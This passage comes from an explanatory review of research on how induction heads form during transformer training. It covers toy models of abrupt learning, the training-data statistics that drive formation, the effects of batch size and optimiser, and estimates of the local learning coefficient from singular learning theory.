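Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, had already given a similar explanation for in-context classification. Reddy studied a minimal attention-only network, then modeled the induction head even more simply, with three numbers in place of weight matrices. In this model, the abrupt change comes from learning the three numbers in sequence, each nested inside the next. Reddy sets the attention scores directly, so the model does not explain how gradient descent on ordinary weights would produce them. Muşat and colleagues match Reddy's numbers one to one with α, β and γ, and offer their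 proof as the missing explanation.

Singh and colleagues describe their three subcircuits as a different set from Reddy's. But if Muşat and colleagues are right about how the two sets correspond, they are much alike, since both include looking back, matching and copying. The evidence for them differs more, because Reddy tracked quantities during normal training, while Singh and colleagues intervened in training.

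### When a simpler answer comes first

A model can have learned part of a task even while its loss is flat. The models of Singh and colleagues had already learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence when their loss was on its plateau. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) asked whether learning a partial solution like this can delay learning the full one.

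They trained small transformers on Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Every sequence came from a new random chain with two or three symbols, so the model had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. If symbol i has occurred N_i times so far and symbol j has followed it c_ij times, the best estimate that j comes next is

(c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

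where k is the number of symbols. With two symbols, if B has followed A on 5 of 8 occasions, the estimate is 6/10. The models learned to compute this with a "statistical" induction head, which attends to everything that followed earlier copies of the current symbol instead of to a single match.

At first, the models gave every symbol the same probability. Then they used the frequency of each symbol in the sequence and ignored the order. After a plateau, they shifted rapidly to the correct rule. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training chains so that plain frequencies no longer helped, the models learned the correct rule sooner, even when tested on the original kind of chain. The researchers take this as evidence that the simpler solution may delay the circuit's formation, but the altered chains could also have been easier to learn from for another reason.

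For the theory, they reduced the transformer to two sets of weights, one for how far back the first layer looks and one for which symbols the second layer matches. They removed the softmax and replaced the usual loss with a margin loss, which penalises a wrong symbol only if its score comes too close to the right one's. The output then depends on the product of the two sets, and the first layer's gradient depends on how close the second layer is to its correct weights, much as a's growth depended on b. The analysis also predicted that the first layer, before learning to look back one token, would for a time favour looking back any odd number of tokens. They saw the same pattern in ordinary transformers, which suggests that the simplified model captured part of the real process.

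Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, prove that training reaches a circuit of this kind. In their task, each token depends on one earlier token, its parent. The pattern of parents is the same in every sequence, but the probabilities change from one sequence to the next. They show that the gradient of the first attention layer computes, for each pair of positions, a measure of how much one token reveals about the other, the χ² mutual information:

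I(X; Y) = Σ (p(x,y) − p(x)p(y))² / (p(x)p(y))

This is zero when two tokens are independent. Information can only be lost as it passes from token to token, so each token's largest gradient entry is the one for its parent, and the first layer learns to attend to that parent. If every token's parent is the token just before it, the result is a previous-token head.

The proof covers a simplified two-layer transformer and patterns in which no token has two parents. For other patterns, Nichani and colleagues give a construction and experiments but no proof. Muşat and colleagues point out that the training also proceeds in prescribed stages, so the theorem does not show what happens when all the weights change at once. The theorem explains how the gradient can point to the right earlier token, but it does much less to explain why the change in ordinary training is abrupt.

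### A rival account based on chance

In all of these accounts the wait is a slow climb, and its length is more or less fixed by the starting weights and the data. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, an independent researcher's preprint, proposes that the wait is mostly a matter of luck. The comparison is with crystals, which start to grow only after enough molecules happen to line up. On this view, a circuit forms when the noise in training happens to align all its missing parts at once, and aligning all but one earns nothing. The rate of formation is

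J = N × ν × σ(c) × e^(−βK) − D

N is the number of places where the circuit could form, and ν is how often attempts occur during training. σ(c) is the push from relevant data, and c is the share of the training mix that those data make up. K is the number of missing parts, β is the penalty for each one, and D is the rate at which partial circuits break down.

Repeating a training run with different random seeds can help separate the two accounts. If the circuit forms through a slow climb, it should take about the same time in every run. If formation is a rare accident, the waits should vary widely and be memoryless, meaning that a run that has gone a long time without forming the circuit is no closer to forming it than a new run. Dong trained small transformers on a synthetic task with 60 seeds per condition and found both patterns. The waits varied by only about 7 percent in the easiest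 condition and were close to memoryless in the hardest. So each account may describe some tasks, and it is still unclear which one describes induction heads.

Two of Dong's other findings do less to distinguish between the accounts. In one experiment, a five-part circuit with three parts missing took about as long to form as a three-part circuit with all three missing. The product loss predicts much the same, because a part already at full strength barely affects the growth of the others. In Pythia models, removing one head necessary for an ability left a median of 17 percent of that ability, and a product also collapses when one factor goes to zero. The missing-parts experiment also used parity, where the answer is whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Any incomplete set of those bits gives no information about the answer, so partial progress is useless by design,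 whereas in the task of Muşat and colleagues it gets training started.

The rate law also assumes mixing. Before the circuit forms, training noise must move the weights around their current region thoroughly enough that their position no longer depends on where they started. Otherwise, stretches of training don't count as fresh attempts with the same odds of forming the circuit. Dong states that nobody has proved that mixing occurs in transformers trained by stochastic gradient descent. The memoryless waits are consistent with mixing but don't establish it.

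The claim that the wait grows exponentially with the number of missing parts also has limited direct support. Dong measured the wait for two to four parts, a range in which an exponential, a power law and a straight line fit about equally well. Dong also withdrew the measurements for three or more parts on one task, after finding that the network had learned a shortcut that needed only two. For induction in real models, the estimated β is 0.23, so each missing part makes the wait only e^0.23 = 1.26 times as long, compared with at least 11 times in the parity task. Dong's explanation is that in real models the parts that are useful by themselves form early and leave only a small joint step. This is fairly close to the staged learning that Reddy and Muşat and colleagues describe, and less like a blind search for all the parts at once.

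### From toy tasks to pretraining

The order of the stages probably does not carry over to language models. In the task of Muşat and colleagues, looking back one position is the last stage the model learns, because it is useful only for induction. In public Pythia checkpoints, Dong found that the previous-token head formed first, and induction reached its halfway mark after about 1.24 times as many steps. Dong fitted this ratio on five models and used it to predict when induction would form in six others. The median error was 5 percent, although five of the six were Pythia variants trained on a deduplicated version of the same data. The ratio was almost the same in OLMo-1B. The timings are interpolated between checkpoints, so a gap this small is uncertain, but the order makes sense. In ordinary text, the last two words predict the next one better than the last word alone, so a previous-token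 head can help before any induction head exists.

The proportions also differ from those of the three-part example, where the wait is nearly 50 times as long as the rise. In the small models of Olsson and colleagues, the rise ran from about 1 to 3 billion tokens, so the wait was about half as long as the rise. The learning rate was still increasing during the wait, so training had progressed even less by then than the token count suggests. The comparison is rough, but it fits a circuit with fewer missing parts, or parts that did not start from almost nothing.

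The optimizer could account for some of the difference. The calculation above assumes that a small gradient produces a small step, but language models usually train with Adam or AdamW, which divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Without noise, all three strengths would then grow at nearly the same constant speed. The product would reach 10 percent after each strength had grown by 0.45, and 90 percent after another 0.50, so the long plateau would disappear. With noisy batches, a weak but consistent gradient is hard to distinguish from random variation, and progress slows again. How long the wait lasts in pretraining therefore depends on noise as well as the number of parts, so Dong's question is worth taking seriously even if the rate law turns out to be wrong.

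Larger models also have many heads that could fill each role. When Singh and colleagues trained their model with only one active head in the second layer, it still learned the task, but later than with all eight. Barez and colleagues write that induction becomes more complex in models with more layers and MLPs, but still works by passing context between layers. So interacting parts plausibly cause the phase change in large models too, but the direct evidence comes from a two-layer model. Singh and colleagues estimate that clamping takes about three times as much compute per training step as measuring an existing checkpoint. They suggest it could still be practical in large language models, because an isolated subcircuit forms in far fewer steps than the whole circuit.

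## Which properties of the training data make induction heads form?

An induction head helps only where text repeats itself, so researchers have tested how the statistics of a whole corpus affect its formation. These experiments do not show which individual documents had the most influence.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested whether properties that distinguish natural language from a typical machine-learning dataset lead a transformer to learn from context. In natural language, words come in bursts, a few words are very common while most are rare, and a word's meaning can change with its context. The researchers built sequences from 1,623 classes of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed eight images, each followed by its label, and then a query image for the model to label.

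Each class normally kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise labels in its weights, or copy the label from earlier in the sequence if the query's class had appeared there. In "bursty" sequences, the query's class appeared three times among the eight pairs. A second class also appeared three times, so choosing the most common label would not work.

Two tests measured the model's use of context and memory separately. The first used new classes with randomly assigned labels, so the model could only get the right label from the context. In the second, the query's class was familiar but absent from the context, so the model had to recall the label from training.

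Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning improved as the share of bursty sequences rose. With that share fixed at 90 percent, it also improved as the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800. They created the extra classes needed to reach 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images. In-context learning required both burstiness and many classes. It also improved when each class had several possible labels and when the images within a class varied more. Memorisation generally got worse as in-context learning improved.

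Skewed class frequencies were the exception. Chan and colleagues used a Zipfian distribution, in which the class of rank x appears with probability proportional to 1/x^α. With α = 0, all classes were equally common and the model learned only from context. With large α, it mostly memorised. Near α = 1, roughly the value for natural languages, it memorised the ten most common classes and still learned new ones from context. Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may differ in other training setups.

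These experiments measured behaviour and did not look for induction heads. They also tested which of two strategies a model learns, rather than how fast a circuit forms. In Singh and colleagues' task, where memorising labels is impossible, having more classes slowed the formation of the induction circuit. Having many classes probably favours in-context learning because it slows memorisation even more.

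### What a repeated pair is worth

Two tiny invented corpora show what an induction head has to gain from repetition. Each text mentions someone called Ada twice.

| Text | Reliable corpus | Unreliable corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada Flint … Ada Flint | Ada Flint … Ada Flint |
| 2 | Ada Moss … Ada Moss | Ada Moss … Ada Moss |
| 3 | Ada Reed … Ada Reed | Ada Reed … Ada Vale |
| 4 | Ada Vale … Ada Vale | Ada Vale … Ada Reed |

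In both corpora, each surname follows "Ada" a quarter of the time. A model that predicts each word only from the one before it will give each surname a probability of 1/4, for a loss of ln 4 = 1.39 nats. In the reliable corpus, copying the earlier surname removes all of that loss at the second "Ada".

In the unreliable corpus, the surname repeats only half the time. Suppose a larger corpus followed the same pattern, with the mismatches spread evenly over the other three surnames. The best prediction would give probability 1/2 to the earlier surname and 1/6 to each of the others, for an average loss of ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 6 = 1.24 nats. Copying would save only 0.14 nats, about 90 percent less than when the surname always repeats. At a reliability of 1/4, copying would save nothing because the earlier surname would give no information about the later one.

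With k possible continuations and a repeat probability of r, the gain is

ln k + r ln r + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(k − 1))

Unreliable repetition reduces the gain less when there are more alternatives. With 1,000 possible surnames, a reliability of one half still preserves 40 percent of the gain.

The average gain per token is also proportional to how often an opportunity to copy arises. Suppose a second "Ada" makes up 10 percent of all tokens in the reliable corpus and 20 percent in the unreliable one. Both corpora then contain the same number of repeated pairs, but copying reduces the average loss by 0.14 nats per token in the first and 0.03 in the second.

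Repetition within the context can also help the circuit start to form. Untrained attention is spread evenly across positions, so a token that appears three times receives three times as much attention as one that appears once. In the recall task of *The emergence of sparse attention*, repeating the relevant item made in-context learning emerge up to four times sooner.

### How much repetition is enough

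*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) measures the frequency and reliability of repetition separately. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence. *Reliability* is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In "violet kettle sings violet kettle hums", two of the six tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 1/3. The second "violet" is followed by "kettle" again, but the second "kettle" is followed by "hums" instead of "sings", so the reliability is 1/2.

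Aoyama and colleagues varied these numbers by generating artificial text from the word-pair statistics of CC100, a collection of web pages. Each sequence had 64 tokens. The first half contained no repeats, and the second half had a chosen frequency and reliability. They trained 60 two-layer transformers, one for each combination, and recorded the highest prefix-matching score of any head.

No model formed induction heads at a reliability of 0.1, however often tokens recurred. At a frequency of 0.1, heads formed once reliability reached 0.3. A corpus with frequency 0.1 and reliability 0.3 therefore produced induction heads, while one with frequency 0.3 and reliability 0.1 did not, although both had the same number of repeated pairs. The invented corpora suggest that this is because a model gains little from each recurrence when reliability is low.

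A fitted curve puts the boundary at

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The curve marks where the predicted best score is 0.5, which requires a reliability of about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1 and about 0.16 at a frequency of 0.9.

Natural text does not fit this boundary. In 64-token stretches of CC100, Aoyama and colleagues measured an average frequency of 0.17 and a reliability of 0.07. At that frequency, the boundary is at a reliability of about 0.30, yet their models formed induction heads when trained on ordinary CC100 text with a 64-token context. The artificial sequences had repetition only in their second half, but the boundary is still above 0.2 after adjusting for that.

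Individual words probably differ widely from the average. "The" recurs constantly with a different word after it, while a rare surname may follow the same first name every time. Aoyama and colleagues gave every token in their artificial text the same chance of repeating, and they say it is an open question whether this imitates language sensibly. Their boundary shows that both quantities matter, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a given corpus is repetitive enough.

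The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, also affects these statistics. A smaller vocabulary breaks more words into pieces, which creates more repeats. In 1,024-token stretches of CC100, reliability was 0.17 with T5's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, and 0.12 with Llama 3's, which has about 128,000.

### Local dependency, categories and word frequencies

A corpus can repeat itself and still differ from language in other ways. In a further experiment, Aoyama and colleagues built nine artificial sources of text that varied three properties:

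- Local dependency, meaning that the current token affects which token is likely to come next
- Categories, or groups of tokens with similar continuations
- The overall distribution of token frequencies, which could be Zipfian, Gaussian or uniform

Categories require local dependency, so three of the twelve combinations were impossible. The table shows where induction heads formed, judged by prefix-matching score.

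| Source of text | Frequency 0.1, reliability 0.1 | Frequency 0.1, reliability 0.3 | Frequency 0.9, reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local dependency and categories | None | Zipfian only | All three distributions |
| Local dependency, no categories | None | None | All three distributions |
| Neither | None | None | None |

No single property was enough to make induction heads form. Some repetition was necessary, and local dependency was also necessary on this measure. Local dependency and heavy repetition together were sufficient. Categories and a Zipfian distribution mattered only near the boundary, where both were needed.

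The evidence for local dependency is weaker on other metrics. When Aoyama and colleagues measured how much a head directly raises the score of the correct token, or how well the whole model completes repeated pairs, some sources without local dependency also produced induction-like behaviour under heavy repetition. Forcing pairs to repeat makes tokens depend on one another, so the final training text did contain some dependency. Aoyama and colleagues could not explain why these heads scored low on prefix matching, but suggest the models might have learned another mechanism.

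The sources without local dependency were also much less predictable, with 9.5 to 13.3 bits of uncertainty about the next token, compared with 6.2 to 6.5 for the others. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of dependency from that of predictability.

### Batch size and context length

Two models can learn from the same text and still form induction heads at different times. Batch size, B, is the number of sequences used in each update of the weights, and context length, C, is the number of tokens in each sequence. Aoyama and colleagues varied both while training small models on a billion tokens of CC100. They dated formation to the first bend in the prefix-matching curve, where its rise begins. Including larger models and six from the Pythia suite, 35 models gave the formula

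U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where U is the number of updates before the rise. For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, the numerator is about 574,000, and the two terms below it are 2.79 and 73.5. The prediction is 574,000/(2.79 × 73.5), or about 2,800 updates, which is 46 million tokens. Three runs with these settings took about 3,200 updates on average.

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates before induction heads form by 23 percent, but raises the number of tokens by 55 percent because each update uses twice as many tokens. When formation is timed in tokens, the result therefore depends partly on the batch size. Model size had no detectable effect on when the heads formed, as in the models of Olsson and colleagues.

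For Pythia, with a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. This is plausible, since the first strong head appeared between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens in Xu's measurements. The comparison isn't an independent test, because the formula was fitted partly to Pythia models.

OLMo is harder to fit to the formula. It processed about as many tokens per update as Pythia, but Xu checked it at 2, 10 and 23 billion tokens and first found three induction heads at 23 billion. Xu's threshold detects heads once they are strong, not when they start to form, which may explain part of the gap. The two models also differ in training text, architecture and other settings that the formula leaves out.

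Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts. This correlation is inflated because both counts include batch size times context length as a factor. When they predicted the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula explained 77 to 93 percent of the variation on a logarithmic scale.

The choice of metric affects the timing more than any of these errors. The formula predicts about 9,200 updates for the worked example when it is fitted to the model's accuracy at completing repeated pairs, more than three times as many. Accuracy counts only cases where the correct token ranks first, so it doesn't change when the model moves that token from near the bottom of the ranking to second place.

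Longer contexts sped up induction head formation here but delayed it in Muşat and colleagues' task. In their task, the model answers one query per sequence, so extra pairs only add distractors. A language model predicts every token, so a longer sequence gives it more to learn from in each update. Longer stretches of natural text also contain more repeated pairs.

To separate these last two effects, Aoyama and colleagues kept batch size and context length fixed and selected natural text to vary how many pieces contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster once it had begun. They found no significant effect on when the rise began, but the correlation was −0.64 (p = 0.12), so the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. No induction heads formed when only 30 percent of the pieces contained a repeated pair. They also didn't form in natural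 text with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

Induction heads may form later again at the longest contexts. Aoyama and colleagues saw signs of this with a batch size of 128 and suggest that distractors begin to outweigh the benefits, but they have not confirmed it. Earlier formation did not guarantee a better model. With training fixed at a total of a billion tokens, raising the batch size improved the final loss only up to 64, and larger batches made it worse.

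### The optimiser and the architecture

The circuit depends on the model's architecture as well as its training data. Chan and colleagues used the same bursty sequences to train two kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward in an internal state. They matched the networks to the transformer in depth and number of parameters and tried many training settings, but neither kind did better than chance on new classes. The smeared-key experiment showed that, within transformers, changing the attention computation can matter as much as changing the text.

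The optimiser affects the timing, though the evidence comes from circuits other than induction heads. *The emergence of sparse attention* studied a regression task that required attention to the relevant tokens but no induction head. Replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one step size for all weights, greatly delayed learning and made the delay grow faster as the task got harder.

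The optimiser's effect may depend on the data. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes part of Adam's advantage over SGD in language models to heavy-tailed data, in which a few items are common and most are rare. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found that models trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, learned rare facts better than models trained with Adam, while both learned common facts well. In the experiments of Chan and colleagues, the model failed to memorise rare classes and had to look them up in context. An optimiser that helps a model memorise rare items sooner could therefore weaken the training pressure to form induction heads, but the Muon experiments measured only how well models learned facts.

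## What does the local learning coefficient measure, and can it show a circuit forming?

Researchers can use the prefix-matching score to tell when an induction head forms because they already know what an induction head does. To find a circuit that nobody has described, they need a measurement that doesn't require knowing the mechanism. One candidate is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which comes from singular learning theory. Sumio Watanabe developed this theory for statistical models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings fit the data equally well. The LLC describes how quickly the set of parameter settings near a solution that fit well enough shrinks as the required fit gets stricter.

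### Counting the settings that work

Suppose a model has a single weight w and a loss of w², which is lowest at w = 0. The loss is below a tolerance ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). At ε = 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2. Dividing ε by 100 shrinks the first interval to a tenth of its length, but the second only to about a third.

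With two weights and a loss of a² + b², the settings with loss below ε fill a disc of area πε, so making ε 100 times smaller makes the area 100 times smaller. The exponent of ε is 1 in this case. With a single weight, it is 1/2 for a loss of w² and 1/4 for a loss of w⁴. This exponent is the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it for models of any size. They draw a small ball around a solution w* and measure the volume V(ε) of the settings inside it whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε approaches zero,

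V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In the three examples above m is 1, so the logarithm drops out. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that a larger ball can lower λ but never raise it, because the point with the lowest λ sets the exponent for the whole ball.

The LLC can also be understood in terms of information. Specifying a smaller region of weights takes more bits, and Lau and colleagues show that each halving of ε adds about λ bits. A solution with a low LLC needs less precise weights, so they treat λ as a measure of the solution's complexity.

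The loss ½(1 − ab)², used earlier as a toy model of a two-part circuit, has two weights, but its LLC at a = b = 1 is only 1/2. This is because a can rise while b falls without changing the loss, as long as their product stays at 1. Similarly, the loss of a real circuit can stay the same when an earlier head writes more strongly and a later head reads more weakly.

### What parameter counts and curvature miss

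If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ is half the number of parameters, so it gives no information beyond the parameter count. In a neural network, some directions don't affect the loss at all, and others affect it only at higher powers. An unused weight contributes nothing to λ, and a weight that enters the loss as w⁴ contributes 1/4.

Curvature is a finer measure than a parameter count, but it misses some of the same differences. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes the curvature at a point. The table compares the Hessian with the LLC for several loss functions of two weights, a and b, at a = b = 0.

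| Loss | Curvature according to the Hessian | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | Both directions | 1 |
| 100a² + 100b² | Both directions, 100 times as strong | 1 |
| a² | One direction | 1/2 |
| a⁴ + b⁴ | None | 1/2 |
| a²b⁴ | None | 1/4 |

The first two losses have the same LLC even though their Hessians differ. In the last two, every entry of the Hessian is zero, but the LLCs are different. Calling a low-LLC solution "broad" or "flat" can therefore mislead, because stretching a bowl makes it broader without changing its LLC.

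### Fit against complexity

Singular learning theory uses the LLC to predict when a learner will switch between solutions. The learner in the theory is Bayesian, so it spreads probability over all parameter settings and updates the probabilities as data arrive. The probability it gives to a region of settings is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. For n examples,

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

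L is the loss at the best point in the region. The first term penalises poor fit and the second penalises complexity. Because n grows faster than ln n, fit matters more as the data accumulate.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 2.00 and an LLC of 10, while solution B has a loss of 1.99 and an LLC of 30.

| Examples | B's advantage in fit | B's cost in complexity | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
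| 5,000 | 50 | 170 | A |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | Neither |
| 50,000 | 500 | 216 | B |

The switch is abrupt. Around the tie, about 1,100 more examples shift the odds from 150 to 1 in favour of A to 150 to 1 in favour of B. A series of these switches would produce stages, each with a lower loss and a higher LLC than the one before.

This explanation of sudden learning differs from the one based on parts that multiply, where tiny gradients cause the delay. Here, the delay occurs because the better solution's advantage in fit does not at first make up for its smaller volume. The n in the formula counts data examples, not training steps, so applying the formula to the progress of a training run is an analogy.

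### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate these volumes directly for a large transformer. Lau and colleagues estimate λ by disturbing the weights and seeing how much the loss rises:

1. Start at a checkpoint w*.
2. Take a series of small, noisy steps, each of the form w ← w − (η/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise. The gradient comes from a random batch of data, and the noise has variance η.
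3. Average the loss over these steps.
4. Subtract the loss at the checkpoint and multiply by nβ.

In the second step, the gradient term pulls the weights toward lower loss, the γ term pulls them back toward the checkpoint, and the noise makes them explore. This sampling method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The setting β, normally 1/ln n, controls how strongly the loss restrains the exploration. The estimate is

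λ̂ = nβ × (average loss while sampling − loss at w*)

For a loss of w² and a negligible γ, the samples converge to a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ). The average loss is then also 1/(2nβ), and multiplying it by nβ gives 1/2, the correct value. For a loss of w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row with nothing in between. The exact coefficients for these networks are known, and the estimates stayed accurate up to 100 million parameters. The estimates can't be checked this way for most networks, including transformers, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing them between similar models rather than reading them as absolute values.

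### Five stages in a small language model

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the estimator to checkpoints from the training of two transformers. One was a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned to do linear regression from examples in its context.

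For each checkpoint of the language model, they ran 20 series of 200 noisy steps, which took about 200 GPU-hours in total. They used the same random noise and the same batches at every checkpoint to make the curve smoother. They then smoothed it further, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and marked a stage boundary wherever the slope was close to zero. They matched the stages to changes in the model only after dividing the run this way.

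| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use word position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads attended increasingly to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads became induction heads, and in-context learning improved |
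| LM5 | 17,000 onward | They found no significant change |

The first boundary closely matches a change in the model's behaviour. Around step 900, the model's predictions were closest to the word-pair statistics of the training text, 0.3 nats above the best possible score. Removing the model's information about word position had almost no effect before that step and a growing effect afterwards.

The stage boundaries line up less clearly with the formation of the induction circuit. The previous-token scores increased slightly in LM2, then rose through both LM3 and LM4. The heads that would later form the circuit also began to compose during LM2, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's output. Hoogland and colleagues detected this with a composition score, which compares weight matrices to measure how much a later head reads from the part of the residual stream that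 an earlier head writes to. The LLC curve has no separate boundary for this early step.

They also write that their prefix-matching score measured attention to the earlier copy of the current token, whereas the usual definition measures attention to the token *after* that copy. This may be a mistake in the description, but a score computed as described would pick out a different kind of head. Even so, these were probably induction heads, given the composition scores and the improvement in in-context learning.

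The LLC fell during LM3, while the previous-token heads were forming. The free-energy account explains steps toward lower loss and higher complexity, so it does not directly predict this fall. A falling LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say a full theory of such stages is still missing. They guess that the fall in LM3 is related to interaction between heads.

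In the regression model, there was a better candidate for the cause of the fall in the LLC. The model first learned to predict without using the context, then learned to use it, and after that the LLC fell for two long stages. During those stages, many weights in the final normalisation step went to zero, which made the output insensitive to many other weights. The model also got worse at handling unusually large inputs.

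The four stages LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five runs of the language model with different random seeds, which supports the idea that the boundaries reflect something regular about training. In three of the five runs, LM5 split into further stages. The match between stages and mechanisms is weaker evidence, because LM2 alone lasts 5,600 steps and a researcher who tracks many measurements will probably find a change in any stage that long. Hoogland and colleagues found no such change in LM5, but they don't claim to have looked for every possible one.

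### One head or one kind of text at a time

An LLC estimate for the whole model cannot show where a change took place. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) narrows the estimate in two ways. The weight-refined LLC varies only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and holds the rest fixed. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen kind of text instead of the training mix. Researchers can combine the two to estimate, for example, how precisely one head's weights must be set for the model to predict code.

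Wang and colleagues used the same type of two-layer model, with eight heads in each layer. The heads' LLC curves started out similar and later separated, but heads with the same function had curves of similar shape. A standard clustering algorithm sorted the curves into groups that matched the types they had assigned from attention patterns and ablations. In the second layer, induction heads had low LLCs, while heads that memorised many common token sequences had high ones. This fits the interpretation of the LLC as a measure of complexity, since the induction rule takes much less information to state than a long list of phrases.

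At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients on the training mix, but on code from GitHub, head 6 had a clearly higher coefficient than head 7. Wang and colleagues predicted from this that head 6 had specialised in the kinds of repetition common in code. They then ablated each head and looked at the examples where the loss rose most. For head 6, these involved more punctuation and special characters, as predicted.

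They suggest that code may have shaped head 6, but the measurement shows only that the head's weights now matter for predicting code. A head could acquire that role from other structured text, such as tables or web markup. Testing whether code shaped the head would require retraining the model with less code.

Wang and colleagues also used the refined LLC to find a circuit they had not known about. They estimated each head's coefficient on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which contains only the simpler patterns that such a model can learn. From LM3 onward, the coefficients of several first-layer heads fell, although ablations showed that these heads still helped to predict common token sequences. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads were shifting from predicting simple sequences to supporting second-layer heads on harder ones.

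To test this, they looked at nested brackets, such as a quotation inside parentheses. One second-layer head specialised in predicting the closing bracket. They replaced the first-layer heads' outputs with averages, but only in the input to that one head. This increased the loss on nested brackets, starting at about the point in training where they expected the change of role. It had little effect on simple brackets by the end of training. The composition scores between the two groups of heads also rose together during LM4. This is the best evidence so far that researchers can use the LLC to find a mechanism they were not looking for, although they still needed ablations to find out what it did.

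### Gradient descent and the Bayesian theory

Gradient descent follows one path through the weights and doesn't keep probabilities for all possible settings, so a theory of Bayesian learning may not apply to it. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, rejects much of the theory but doesn't consider this a serious problem, because gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in experiments. Hoogland and colleagues cite a study of small autoencoders, networks that compress and then reconstruct their input. Under both gradient descent and Bayesian learning, the autoencoders switched abruptly between ways of encoding the data, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly too. Hoogland and colleagues add that the general connection between the two kinds of learning is not yet understood.

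Skalse objects more strongly to the claim that the theory explains why neural networks generalise, or perform well on new data. One argument is that a function with a low LLC may not be simple. Skalse describes a 15-parameter model of polynomials in which, by Skalse's reasoning, the more complicated polynomial has the lower LLC. A commenter on the post questions whether the example works as stated, but grants that such models exist. The commenter says the LLC measures how hard it is to represent a function with a particular model's parameters, and was never meant to measure the function's complexity in general.

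The reply is fairly convincing for research on circuits, because a circuit is one particular way of carrying out a function, so a measure that depends on how the network represents the function is appropriate. Skalse also thinks the theory may help explain sudden shifts in training, which is the use that matters here.

A more serious difficulty is that the theory's results hold as the amount of data goes to infinity. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, another critical post, argues that the errors can be very large at realistic amounts of data because networks have so many parameters. The exact result also requires the flatness of the loss to be exact. For the loss w⁴ + 0.000001w², the true LLC is 1/2, since the w² term dominates very close to zero. But at ε = 0.0001 the interval of good settings has a length of almost exactly 0.2, as it does for w⁴ alone, and the LLC would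 appear to be 1/4 until ε was far below a billionth. In practice, an estimate therefore describes the loss at whatever scale the noisy steps explore. That may well be the relevant scale for training, but Watanabe's theorems do not guarantee it.

### What the sampler actually measures

The definition of the LLC assumes that w* is a local minimum of the loss. A checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one, and during the plateau before a circuit forms, the loss can still fall in some directions. If the noisy steps move in those directions, the average loss can drop below the checkpoint's, which makes the estimate negative.

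The γ term reduces this problem by holding the samples near the checkpoint. With a strong enough pull, Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training. Lau and colleagues had also found that estimates for deep linear networks were accurate at solutions reached by ordinary training, even though these solutions need not be exact minima. But nobody has explained why the estimator gives sensible results far from a minimum. Hoogland and colleagues speculate that it may be measuring the LLC of some other function that has a resting point at the checkpoint. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the γ term ad hoc and proposes measuring volume by how much the model's predictions change, which works away from minima without such a term.

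The pull also changes what the estimator measures. For a loss of kw², ignoring the noise from random batches, the estimate is

λ̂ = nβk / (2nβk + γ)

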